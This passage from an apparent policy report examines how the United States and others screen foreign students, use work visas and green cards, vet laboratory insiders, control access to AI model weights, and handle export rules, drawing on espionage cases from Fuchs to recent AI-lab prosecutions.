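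They had low confidence in this estimate. Their lower figure may be too high because it includes graduates going into every subject, while the authors expected the proclamation to cover only science and engineering. They also thought about three-quarters of the students were heading for master's degrees, and fewer than half of Chinese master's students in the United States study those subjects. But the true number would be much larger if officials counted elite universities such as Tsinghua.

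The estimate also includes people who never apply because they expect a refusal, whom official figures leave out. The table below shows how many temporary visa applications officers found ineligible on each ground. The figures come from the State Department's *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities* for fiscal 2022, its *Table XIX* for 2023 and its 2024 edition.

| Fiscal year | Espionage, sabotage or technology transfer | Any presidential proclamation |
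|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 351 | 1,764 |
| 2023 | 223 | 1,209 |
| 2024 | 136 | 1,102 |

The last column covers every proclamation that suspends entry, so officers recorded at most 1,102 refusals under Proclamation 10043 in 2024. If the proclamation blocks 3,000 people a year, most of them probably never apply. Officers may also refuse a worrying applicant on other grounds. By far the most common, with about three million findings in 2024, is that applicants have not shown they qualify for a temporary visa. For students, this usually means failing to convince the officer that they will go home afterwards, whereas security officials worry that they will take their knowledge home.

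The government also used the proclamation to cancel existing visas. It had canceled more than 1,000 by September 2020, according to Reuters' *US has canceled more than 1,000 visas for Chinese nationals* (2020). The PIE News, which covers international education, describes a doctoral student working on AI for transport who had been in the United States since 2018. In her fifth year she visited her family in China and could not get a visa to return. She had already worked in her American laboratory for years, so the refusal can have protected little except her future work.

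President Biden left the proclamation in place. It lasts until a president revokes it, so it appears to still be in force in December 2026.

### The 2025 announcement

On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those with links to the Communist Party or in "critical fields". He also promised closer scrutiny of future applicants from China and Hong Kong. A spokeswoman said the government would not tolerate the party exploiting American universities or stealing their research, according to WUTC (2025), a public radio station.

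This policy was much broader than Proclamation 10043, because it covered undergraduates and did not require any connection to the military. The Niskanen Center's opinion article *How will revoking Chinese student visas actually work* called the criteria deliberately vague and estimated that the policy could affect more than 150,000 of the roughly 283,000 students from China and Hong Kong.

Nothing on that scale seems to have happened, but the State Department does not appear to have published how many Chinese students lost their visas. The Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* reports that the administration has revoked more than 100,000 visas, but that total covers visas of all kinds.

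Chinese applicants received 46 percent fewer student visas from May to August 2025 than in the same months of 2017, according to a Center for Immigration Studies study covered in the Washington Examiner's *Dramatic decline in visas issued to Chinese and Indian students under Trump* (2026). Rubio's announcement can explain only part of this drop. Chinese enrolment had already fallen from about 370,000 around 2020 to nearly 280,000 by the time he made it, and visas for Indian students, whom it did not concern, fell by 60 percent. The worldwide refusal rate for student visas also reached its highest level in a decade, according to Caixin's *U.S. Student Visas for Chinese and Indian Nationals Plummet Under Trump* (2026). General visa policy probably mattered at least as much as the measures against China.

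### Britain and the Netherlands

Britain separates the security check from the visa application. Under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), foreigners need clearance from the Foreign Office before they apply for a visa to do postgraduate study or research in certain sensitive subjects, unless their nationality is exempt. Times Higher Education's *Overseas researchers in limbo over UK security clearance delays* (2022) lists the exempt nationalities, which include those of the European Union, the United States, Canada and Japan. The American system depends instead on a busy visa officer noticing that an applicant's field is sensitive.

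That produced 19,300 applications to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office in 2017, about as many as the Mantis cases GAO counted for a much larger country. The target is 28 days, but some applicants in 2022 waited as long as six months. Similar waits at the University of St Andrews led its local MP, Wendy Chamberlain, to call for a parliamentary debate (Times Higher Education's *‘Serious failings’ in UK security checks on researchers*). The Russell Group of research universities complained of "severe delays" in fields including computer science, and said they were making researchers withdraw from important projects (Research Professional News' *Russell Group says Academic Technology Approval Scheme backlog risks putting researchers off*). These complaints concern the worst cases, so they can't be compared with GAO's average of 67 days.

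The Dutch government has planned its own screening of researchers who want to work with sensitive technology. Because this is still a proposal, there are no refusals or delays to compare with Britain's, but the government would face the same choice between checking everyone in a field and checking only some nationalities.

### Two kinds of mistake

Any of these checks can refuse a harmless applicant or admit a harmful one.

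| Check | Harmless person it could keep out | Harmful person it could let in |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-transfer ground and Mantis | A student whose field happens to match a word on the list | Someone who hides an illegal plan, or who plans to take home only uncontrolled knowledge |
| Proclamation 10043 | A Beihang graduate who never did military work | A graduate of an unlisted university whose laboratory did, or anyone on a work visa |
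| 2025 announcement | A computer science student with no interest in weapons or politics | Someone who conceals party ties and studies a field that officials don't consider critical |
| ATAS | A researcher who loses a job offer while waiting for clearance | Someone with an exempt passport who works for another government |

A low refusal rate doesn't show that either mistake is rare. If 100 of the 20,000 people in a year's Mantis cases planned to pass on controlled technology, a check that caught 80 of them and wrongly refused 1 percent of everyone else (199 people) would miss 20. If 1,000 people planned to do so, a check that still caught only 80 and wrongly refused 190 others would miss 920. The refusal rate would be about 1.4 percent in both cases, which fits GAO's figure of under 2 percent.

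Officials cannot easily find out which of these is closer to the truth. They never see what a refused student would have done in an American laboratory. They may not detect it when someone they admitted later passes on know-how, particularly in conversation back in China. Much of that transfer is also legal, so detecting it would not lead to a prosecution. No government record includes the students who were deterred from applying.

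The State Department could test whether a student's university predicts risk by looking at students it admitted before 2020. It could take students who arrived in, say, 2015 and compare the share of graduates from the eleven universities who later worked for China's armed forces or defence companies with the share from unlisted universities. If the shares were similar, the university would be a poor test of risk. The comparison would not show what the graduates had learned in America or whether it helped the military.

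### The security case and the universities' case

The White House justified Proclamation 10043 by arguing that China uses some students, mostly postgraduates and postdoctoral researchers, to collect technology. It considered people with past links to the People's Liberation Army especially easy for the Chinese authorities to pressure or recruit. The nuclear programmes that sent their own scientists abroad to train give this argument some support, as does the Corson panel's worry about long-term visitors. Senator Tom Cotton wanted to go much further and bar most Chinese citizens from graduate study in science and engineering, according to the American Institute of Physics. That would have kept out nearly 19,000 new students a year, a great many of them almost certainly harmless.

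Universities and exchange groups object mainly to the loss of foreign students and talent. AAU, which represents leading American research universities, blames the government's actions and rhetoric, along with research cuts, for falling interest among foreign students. New international enrolment fell by 17 percent in the 2025–26 academic year. The US-China Education Trust argues that restrictions deprive American employers of talent, and that Chinese students who know the United States make conflict less likely. Universities also have a financial reason to oppose restrictions, because they earn fees from these students, but some security specialists share their objection to broad criteria. Zwetsloot and colleagues quote two, Anja Manuel and Kathleen Hicks, who supported a narrow reading of the proclamation and warned that a broad one would drive talented people to China and other countries.

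The case for refusal is strongest for someone who has worked for the Chinese military and wants to join a closely related project. It is much weaker for a 22-year-old whose only warning sign is the university she attended. If she wants to study machine learning, her group will publish most of the research she would see in her first years anyway. She would need several years and at least one more application to reach the secrets of a frontier AI company, and by then officials and employers would have much more evidence about her.

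## Using work visas and permanent residence to attract and keep experts

A government can also hold on to AI know-how by keeping the people who have it, so that they don't take it to a laboratory in, say, Shenzhen. The United States has mostly managed this without planning it. Roughly three-quarters of foreigners who earn science and engineering doctorates there on temporary visas are still in the country five years later, according to Forum Together's *Recent Administration Policies Will Undermine the H-1B Visa Program* (2026). But they usually spend years on temporary permits before they can settle permanently, and since September 2025 the government has tried to make several of those permits more expensive or harder to keep.

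### From student visa to green card

| Stage | Main test | Cap or queue | Length | Tie to an employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-1 student visa | A university place, enough money, and an intention to go home | None | Roughly the length of the course | None, but few rights to work |
| Optional Practical Training (OPT), the post-study work permission | A job related to the degree | None | One year, or up to three for science and engineering graduates | Loose, since graduates can change jobs |
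| H-1B | A specialist job that needs at least a bachelor's degree | 85,000 new places a year; universities and non-profit research bodies are exempt | Three years, renewable to six, or longer for people in the green-card queue | Each new employer must file its own petition |
| O-1 | "Extraordinary ability" | None | Up to three years, then extensions | An employer or agent must petition |
| Employment-based green card | Depends on the category | About 140,000 a year, including family members, with limits by country of birth | Permanent | Usually an employer sponsors the application; none afterwards |

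The O-1 visa suits many AI researchers because it has no lottery. An applicant without a major international prize must provide at least three of eight kinds of evidence, such as scholarly articles, original contributions of major significance or high pay. Researchers with well-known papers can often do this, but it may be harder for someone who joined a frontier company early and has published little since, because her best work is secret.

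Employers don't file Form I-129, which includes an export certification, for graduates on OPT, so a graduate could work at a laboratory for up to three years before her employer had to put its export analysis on record. The employer would still need a licence to give her access to controlled technology.

Doctoral students often first work at an AI company as interns. Foreign students usually do these internships under Curricular Practical Training, but in August 2026 the government said that universities could authorise it only if the degree required every student to do an internship. Harvard, MIT and other universities paused some authorisations, according to Forum Together. Few doctorates in machine learning require an internship, so the change could cut off one of the main ways AI companies find foreign recruits.

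### Choosing who gets an H-1B

Congress allows 65,000 ordinary H-1B visas a year and 20,000 more for people with advanced American degrees. When employers registered more candidates than that, the government used to choose among them mostly at random. In December 2025, the Department of Homeland Security issued a rule replacing this with a lottery weighted by pay (DHS 2025). A candidate gets between one and four entries, depending on how the offered wage compares with local wages for the same occupation.

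The Congressional Research Service's *New H-1B Fee and Other Recent H-1B Developments* puts the lowest of the four wage levels at about the 17th percentile of local pay in the occupation and the highest at about the 67th. If each lottery entry had a 20 percent chance of winning, a graduate at the lowest level, with one entry, would have a 20 percent chance of a visa, and an engineer at the highest level, with four entries, would have about a 59 percent chance.

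Frontier laboratories should do well under this system because they pay far more than most employers. Start-ups and new graduates will probably do worse. But the rule favors high pay in any job, so a well-paid accountant gets the same four entries as a researcher who knows how to train a frontier model.

### The $100,000 fee

On 19 September 2025 President Trump proclaimed that employers would have to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition for a worker outside the United States. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the government later exempted most people already in the country, including students changing to an H-1B, and said that exceptions in the national interest would be "extraordinarily rare". So an American laboratory could hire Lin from her doctorate without paying the fee, but would owe $100,000 to bring over a researcher with the same skills from Zurich. It could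 avoid the fee by getting the Zurich researcher an O-1.

Judges have disagreed about whether the $100,000 H-1B visa fee is a restriction on entry or a tax. In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington, D.C. treated it as a restriction and upheld it under the president's broad power over who enters the country. An appeals court heard the challengers' appeal in March 2026, according to the law firm Ogletree. In June Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts ruled for 20 states and struck the fee down as a tax that Congress had never authorised. He suspended his ruling four days later, which briefly brought the fee back (Klasko, 2026). On 24 July the First Circuit appeals court refused to keep the fee in force during the appeal (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, Reuters). A Californian judge has also thrown out the policies implementing the fee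 because the agencies broke the rules for making regulations (Law360, *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*).

In September 2026, Trump nevertheless extended the H-1B fee until 21 September 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). Litigation was still blocking the fee in mid-October. The law firm Fredrikson does not expect a final First Circuit decision until 2027, and the government would probably go to the Supreme Court if it lost.

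When Trump extended the $100,000 H-1B fee, he said it had cut registrations by large IT outsourcing firms by 92 percent (Kulkarni (2026), in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee for another year*). The fee may not explain the whole drop, because the weighted lottery began in the same season and also hurts firms that pay less. Employers still filed enough petitions to fill all 85,000 places, even though petitions through American consulates fell by 91 percent. Many employers probably switched to hiring people already in the country.

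A second fee would apply to those people too. In August 2026 DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the cap, wherever the worker is. DHS says the fee would recover the costs of the immigration system, which gives it a different legal basis from the fee that Sorokin struck down. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, warns that the charge could leave some of the 85,000 places unused, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. A frontier laboratory could afford the fee for Lin, but a start-up might not be able to. The administration is also considering a fee of around $100,000 for OPT but has not published the text.

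Other proposals would make it harder to stay. An H-1B worker who loses her job now has up to 60 days to find another employer, and DHS wants to abolish that period. In October 2026 it also proposed that officials stop deferring to earlier approvals when deciding on extensions, according to the Indian newspaper Deshbandhu (2026). If an AI company dismissed a Chinese researcher after the 60-day period was abolished, she might have to leave the country at once, taking what she had learned at the company with her. A Chinese laboratory could then recruit her more easily than if she had two months to find another American job.

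### The green-card queue and export law

Skilled workers can get green cards in several categories. EB-1, the first preference, includes people of extraordinary ability and outstanding researchers. EB-2, the second, is for people with advanced degrees or exceptional ability. Most EB-2 applicants need an employer that has tried and failed to find an American for the job, but the government can waive this requirement if the applicant's work is in the national interest.

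The law generally limits people born in any one country to 7 percent of the places, so applicants born in India and China wait much longer than others. Each application has a priority date, which marks the person's place in the queue. The State Department's Visa Bulletin for October 2025 gave these cut-off dates:

| Category | Born in China | Born in India |
|---|---|---|
| EB-1 | December 2022, nearly 3 years earlier | February 2022, over 3½ years earlier |
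| EB-2 | April 2021, 4½ years earlier | April 2013, 12½ years earlier |

The dates move from month to month, sometimes backwards, and show only how long the people at the front of the queue have waited. David Bier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated in 2023 that an Indian applicant joining the EB-2 or EB-3 queue would wait more than a century at the current rate.

A worker remains a foreign person under export law until she gets a green card. If Lin's employer applied for hers in her first year and she waited four and a half years in EB-2, it would need a licence for her work on fast converters for that whole period. It would also have to repeat its export-control certification with each new H-1B petition. If she moved to a competitor with the same controlled technology, that company would need its own licence and petition. Her Indian colleague could be in this position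 for most of his career, although licence exceptions cover more of the technology he might see.

The queue for permanent residence depends on country of birth, so an engineer born in Shanghai who is now a Canadian citizen waits with applicants from China, even though the EAR treat him as Canadian. Officials therefore apply a stricter standard to his permanent residence than to his access to controlled technology, which is hard to justify on security grounds.

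A green card would also let Lin change jobs freely within the United States, which may be good for the country but worrying for an employer that wants to keep its secrets.

### Attempts to favour AI experts

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, recommended giving green cards to foreigners who earned science and engineering doctorates at American universities. In 2022 the House passed a bill that would have exempted many of these graduates from the annual limits on green cards. Congress dropped the exemption from the final law, the CHIPS and Science Act, which funded chip factories and research.

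President Biden tried to act without Congress. His October 2023 executive order on AI told agencies to speed up visas for AI experts and clarify the routes for people of extraordinary ability. Homeland Security updated its guidance on the O-1 and some green-card categories. In December 2024 the State Department removed China and India from a list of countries whose exchange visitors, in many cases, had to go home for two years before they could get an H-1B or a green card. The Labor Department asked whether to add AI jobs to its list of shortage occupations, which would have let employers skip the search for an American worker, but it did not do so.

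Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. That did not automatically cancel the agencies' changes, but the agencies had never been able to shorten the queue much, because only Congress can raise the limits. During the 2024 campaign, Trump suggested giving foreign graduates a green card with their diploma, but nothing came of it. His "Gold Card", which he created on the same day as the $100,000 fee, lets an employer support a worker's application with a $2 million gift. The worker still needs a place in EB-1 or EB-2, so it would not get Lin past the queue.

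### Rival offers

Britain's Global Talent visa lasts up to five years at a time and does not tie the holder to an employer. Researchers can qualify through a recognised fellowship or the endorsement of a body such as the Royal Society, and can apply to settle after three years. For Chinese or Indian researchers, this is a much faster route to permanent residence than the American EB-2 green card, though British laboratories usually pay less than Californian ones.

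Canada directly recruits people who hold US H-1B work visas. In July 2023 it offered them 10,000 open work permits and received enough applications to fill the places within two days. In its 2025 budget, it announced a new accelerated pathway for them. The quick response in 2023 shows that many H-1B holders wanted another option, but it does not show how many moved, since people could get a permit as a backup and stay in the United States.

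China launched its K visa in October 2025 for young science and technology graduates, who need no job offer or sponsor. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi called it a "powerful magnet" for global talent in a letter to the Trump administration. But the official announcement left unclear whether holders could take ordinary jobs, and few foreigners become permanent residents of China.

The K visa is also irrelevant to Chinese citizens, who need no visa to return to China. The government tries to bring them back through recruitment programmes. Reuters reported in 2023 that one programme, Qiming, offered help with buying a home and typical signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000). A top AI researcher may earn more than that in a year in California, but the offer is more attractive to someone who faces several more years on temporary permits.

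### More experts, more possible spies

Admitting more foreign experts also gives foreign intelligence services more people to recruit. A green card does not remove this risk. Lin's parents might still live in Wuhan, where officials could pressure them, and the US government would no longer review her access to controlled technology.

The usual argument against making experts leave is that they take their know-how with them. Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist, had applied for American citizenship before officials withdrew his security clearance in 1950 on suspicion of Communist ties. They kept him in the country for five years and then deported him to China, where he led the missile programme. China might have built missiles without him, with Soviet help at first, but it is hard to see what the United States gained by deporting him.

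This reply is strongest for people who already have valuable knowledge. A student whom the United States never admits takes no know-how from the country, so the case for admitting her depends on what she would contribute and how likely she is to stay.

Even for experienced staff, the case for keeping them depends on what they can access. Suppose that one of a laboratory's 100 Chinese researchers would spy for China if they all stayed, and that 30 would join Chinese competitors if they all had to leave. Keeping them is better unless the spy would do more damage than 30 people working from memory. That is unlikely if she can pass on only what she remembers, but she might well do more damage if she can copy the weights of the laboratory's best model. A quick green card is therefore much safer if the laboratory gives few people, of any nationality, access to the weights.

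## Vetting staff and dividing access inside a laboratory

Most people at a frontier AI laboratory never need to copy the weights of its best model. The laboratory can therefore employ foreign experts more safely if it gives each person only the access their job requires and vets those with the most access most carefully. Chip companies and defence contractors have long done this through technology control plans.

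### What goes into a plan

Employers must include a technology control plan when they apply for a deemed-export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) ask how the employer will keep controlled technology from foreign staff who aren't authorised to see it. The Bureau looks for six things in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. A frontier laboratory has reasons to write a plan even if it needs no licence. The control list has had no entry for model weights since November 2026, so protecting them is largely up to the company.

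The laboratory starts by listing what it has and ranking each item by how much harm a leak would do. Model weights, training code, training recipes and the results of weapons-related safety tests would come near the top.

The laboratory then decides who can reach each item. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends letting only authorised users start or change a training run. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes much further because it is meant to stop the world's most capable intelligence services. The draft would keep weights in isolated "weight enclaves", where only tested and signed code can run and nobody can program interactively. A physical limit on the outgoing connection would slow down a thief who got past everything else. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying two terabytes of weights would take nearly eight months.

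A limit on how much data can leave the laboratory does not protect a training recipe, which may fit in one message. The laboratory can only restrict who hears about the recipe, and then a team may waste weeks on an experiment that another team already knows will fail. The Manhattan Project had the same problem. General Leslie Groves wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required, but Robert Oppenheimer held a weekly colloquium at Los Alamos where they discussed each other's work.

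Plans also go out of date as people change projects. Stony Brook University's *Technology Control Plans* tells researchers to consult its security office before they change the staff, access or technology that a plan covers. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, a company would rescreen employees every 13 to 18 months, with those who have the most access screened most often. It could suspend access when warning signs appeared. The company should also remove old permissions when someone changes teams, because otherwise a researcher who has worked on five projects may be able to open the files of all five.

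### Matching the checks to the access

Khawam and Schnabel proposed a graduated scheme in Just Security in July 2026, soon after Commerce lifted its order against Anthropic.

| What the employee can do | Check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work, which covers most staff | Immigration status and government lists of restricted people |
| Query unreleased models, or run tests for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers | A review of "substantive contacts" with certain countries |
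| Move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, closer scrutiny of foreign ties and finances, and continuing checks |

The contacts review comes from the ITAR, which let some employers screen staff this way instead of relying on nationality alone. The employer asks whether someone regularly travels to the countries concerned, stays in contact with their officials or citizens, or has business or financial ties there. For the most sensitive roles, Khawam and Schnabel would adapt the US government's guidelines for security clearances.

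The scheme works better for model weights and weapons tests than for training recipes. A researcher who knows how the company trained its next model but can't copy the weights might get only the middle level of scrutiny.

Thiergart and colleagues propose sorting staff into five levels. All of them would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for government clearances, and the company would interview people at the top two levels and their references. From the third level up, employees would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at the fourth would also give notice of travel, and those at the fifth would accept restrictions after they left the company.

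The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough to stop a major intelligence service using only the sources that private employers may lawfully consult. It also leaves open how to screen people who aren't US citizens to an equivalent standard, which is a serious gap for companies that recruit worldwide. An American employer may find it hard to verify that an applicant worked in Shenzhen ten years ago, and a foreign intelligence service could help the applicant fake that job.

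### Models that produce controlled technology

A traditional plan protects files that already exist, but an AI model can write new ones. The export rules define controlled technology by its content, whether a person or a machine produced it. Suppose a Chinese engineer on a work visa asks an internal model to improve a circuit, and it gives her a design for a converter fast enough to be on the control list. Her employer may have made a deemed export, even though nobody at the company had seen the design before.

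Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute asked publicly available models from four American developers straightforward questions about several categories of military equipment. The institute worked with an expert who had previously analysed for the State Department whether items fell under the ITAR. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category. Nobody built anything from the answers, so the tests don't show that the designs would have worked. But developers' internal models may be more capable than their public ones and have fewer safeguards.

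Because models learn mostly from public text, their answers will often fall under the exemption for published information. But a model can also combine scattered facts into something that nobody has published, and giving that answer to one user does not publish it. According to the article, neither Commerce nor State had issued authoritative guidance on the question, so a laboratory can't be sure how they would treat a borderline answer. It also can't classify every answer in real time, because an expert may need hours to classify one.

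Khawam and Schnabel therefore want laboratories to log what employees ask internal models and what the models answer. An ordinary access log would show only that the engineer used the model that afternoon. A log of the conversation would let the company find the converter design, determine whether it had broken the rules and report itself if it had. But the engineer would still know the design. The logs would also contain many of the laboratory's best ideas, because researchers discuss their work with the models, so the company would have to guard them about as closely as its recipes.

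The State Department's policy of denying ITAR licences for Chinese nationals is harder to work around. Just Security suggests keeping them out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, while letting them use the model for other work. This would exclude far fewer people than the June order did, and bar them from far less. It would also limit the paperwork, since BIS now requires a separate licence application for each foreign person.

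### Government help with vetting

Intelligence agencies have information about foreign spies that employers lack. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days (by 3 October). The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, sharing intelligence about threats and testing the companies' defences. The memorandum does not require any company to accept this help, or any agency to vet a particular employee.

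The agencies do not appear to have announced a vetting programme since. On 8 December the NSA said it was working with AI companies against foreign intelligence services that target "their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*), but it did not say whether this included vetting. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies are also hiring experts from US intelligence.

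The Pentagon turned to AI to check the China ties of professors it funds after a watchdog criticised understaffing (Sternstein, 2026, *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*). Experts warned that the software could misunderstand research partnerships and miss espionage unless people made the final judgement. An agency that struggles to vet professors may also be unable to vet thousands of AI researchers quickly.

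### What employment law allows

US immigration law has banned most citizenship discrimination in hiring since 1986. It protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most green card holders. Export law treats all of them as US persons, so an employer can't cite the deemed-export rule as a reason to reject them.

In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that for several years it had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and had refused to consider them. SpaceX had said that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and green card holders. The department dropped the case in February 2025 before any ruling on the merits. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 after the department said it had combined its export checks with the check that every new employee may legally work, and had required green card holders to show a foreign passport. It is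 safer to keep the two checks separate and to ask about citizenship for export purposes only when the job involves controlled technology.

People on work visas have less protection. An employer may generally refuse to hire anyone who needs a visa, but a separate civil rights law also protects visa holders from discrimination by national origin. A laboratory that hired Indians on H-1Bs but rejected every equally qualified Chinese applicant would run a serious legal risk, unless a government security rule required the rejections.

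Privacy law restricts vetting based on conduct, particularly in California, where most frontier laboratories have their headquarters. If an employer there orders a report from an outside firm that investigates someone, state law requires the employer to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get the person's written permission and let them ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

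Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the laboratory only a recommendation. They also suggest that Congress could override the state's procedural requirements for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Either change would make checks easier, but a researcher who lost her job because an agency confused her with someone of the same name might never find out why. If the government takes on this role, it should give employees a way to appeal to someone who can see the evidence.

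### What known insiders show about nationality

Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union a description of the plutonium bomb, was a German Communist who had fled to Britain in 1933. MI5, the British security service, had a 1934 report that he was a Communist, but officers gave it little weight because it came from the German consulate in Bristol. He joined the British bomb project in 1941, began passing secrets to the Soviet Union that year and became a British citizen in 1942. When he joined the American project in late 1943, the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was safe.

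A rule against Soviet citizens would not have stopped Fuchs, because he was never one. Barring everyone born abroad would have stopped him, but it would also have kept out Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, and Enrico Fermi. It would still have missed Theodore Hall, an American-born physicist at Los Alamos who also gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb. Conduct-based vetting failed in Fuchs's case too, because MI5 had the most important warning sign on file and discounted it.

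A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who was a software engineer at Google, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about AI for China's benefit, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. His nationality was a correct warning sign in this case, but there were more specific ones. Prosecutors alleged that Ding hid his roles at two Chinese companies from Google, and that a colleague scanned his badge to make him appear to be at work while he was in China (Tucker, 2024). Google learned about one of the companies three days after he resigned. It might have noticed a problem earlier by comparing his badge records with his login locations.

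The OpenAI case is still before the courts. Prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, hid a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room that he wasn't authorised to enter. It stayed there for several days until someone found it on 30 September 2026. In filings described in ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026), prosecutors also say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him to an AI venture. His lawyers say he had lived in the United States for 15 years, was about to have his citizenship interview, and had already booked flights to Saudi Arabia for paternity leave before the alleged bugging. A judge ordered him held without bail as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). In November he pleaded not guilty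 to the single charge, illegally intercepting oral communications, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

Alfozan had held a green card since 2020, according to his lawyers, so OpenAI would not have needed a deemed-export licence for him, and the June order's "foreign person" test would not have covered him. A rule requiring staff to report foreign contacts might have covered his alleged conversations with the royal, but someone planning to spy would probably not report them, and many AI engineers get innocent job offers from abroad. If the prosecutors are right, a lock on the conference room might have helped more than checking his immigration status or requiring him to report foreign contacts, since cameras recorded him going in but apparently nothing stopped him.

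### The case for each approach

Nationality rules are easy to apply and hard to evade, and they take effect on an employee's first day, before the laboratory has seen how the employee behaves. Governments also have more power over their own citizens than over other people. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to support intelligence work, and officials can put pressure on relatives who still live there. Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) report in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* that the Alfozan arrest strengthened this view in Silicon Valley, where some technology leaders now call the reliance on foreign talent a security risk.

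Nationality could be a strong signal of spying risk and still be a poor reason to exclude people. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 are Chinese citizens, and that one in 200 of the Chinese citizens would spy for China, compared with one in 4,000 of everyone else. The Chinese employees would then be 20 times as risky. Barring them all would remove about five-sixths of the expected spies, but the laboratory would also lose 199 harmless researchers, many of whom might go to its competitors. Nobody knows the real rates, and a handful of prosecutions can't establish them, particularly if investigators look harder at Chinese employees than at others.

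Conduct-based vetting lets the laboratory keep most of those 199, and it can also catch an American like Hall or a green card holder. Its main weakness is that a careful spy hides the relevant conduct. It can also become a nationality rule in effect. A contacts review may flag nearly all Chinese researchers, since even one who only phones her parents every week has continuing contact with Chinese citizens. Questions about undisclosed jobs, foreign government money and contact with officials would distinguish among researchers better.

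I expect nationality rules to be most useful where the government has identified a specific technology that must not reach a specific country. A laboratory would protect its own secrets better by reducing how many people can take them. If only ten employees can copy the weights, it can examine all ten closely, whatever their nationality. It can also require two of them to approve any transfer, so that someone like Fuchs, who passed every check, would need an accomplice.

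## Restricting where experts may travel and work next

A researcher who resigns takes her knowledge with her, even if the laboratory has secured its files. Governments have therefore tried to stop experts from leaving the country or to limit whom they work for next. In the early 1950s, for example, the United States kept more than a hundred Chinese scientists and students from going home.

### Qian Xuesen

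The best known was Qian Xuesen, who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and worked on classified rocket projects. After he lost his security clearance in 1950, he tried to leave for China, but officials stopped him. According to *Certain Mainland Chinese Prevented from Departing From the United States*, a 1954 State Department memorandum by Drumright, the Justice Department began holding people back in late 1950. In 1952 a government committee proposed that the Defense Department decide whose training made their departure dangerous. By 1954 the government was keeping 120 people from leaving under this procedure. Drumright thought that "very few if any" of them were outstanding enough to endanger American security by working in China.

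He also complained that the policy was hurting talks about Americans in Chinese prisons, because it let Beijing accuse Washington of the same thing. Officials had lifted all the other restraining orders by late March 1955, according to the State Department's *Telegram 678 to Geneva*, and they lifted Qian's on 3 August. Qian told the immigration service that he would sail on 17 September. Officials had earlier ordered his deportation, but by then they described such returns as voluntary. Writers still disagree about whether he was forced to leave.

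Any American secrets Qian remembered were about five years old when he left, but he still knew how to do the work. He wrote that "the pressing problem was to teach." According to an obituary in The Independent, he trained Chinese engineers in the techniques he had learned in the United States, started a library and taught people how to research aeronautics.

Historians dispute how much this mattered. Dan Kimball, a former Navy secretary, called the loss of Qian "the stupidest thing this country ever did", and obituaries such as The Week's *Qian Xuesen* repeat the line. Lewis (2009), in *Qian Xuesen (1911-2009)*, considers this partly a myth. He and his co-author Gregory Kulacki found that Qian was not the principal designer of any Chinese rocket or satellite, and that dozens of other scientists, many of them also trained in America, made invaluable contributions. Qian's main role was to push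 the country's leaders towards spaceflight, and his enthusiasm may sometimes have done harm. Kulacki and Lewis (2009) recount in *A Place for One's Mat* that he led the group that began planning a satellite in 1958, but China did not launch one until 1970. Their Chinese sources had passed political review, but the authorities were promoting Qian as a national hero and so had little reason to understate his role.

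China also had a lot of help from the Soviet Union. In *The Cold War and the Reshaping of Transnational Science in China*, Wang reports that in the 1950s the Soviet Union helped to build or equip more than 300 large industrial projects, sent thousands of advisers and trained tens of thousands of Chinese engineers and scientists. China's first ballistic missile, which flew in 1960, was a copy of a Soviet one. Qian may have saved the programme a few years by teaching its first engineers and winning over its political leaders, but it is hard to credit him with more. His detention may have delayed the programme, since China set up its missile academy only after he arrived and proposed one.

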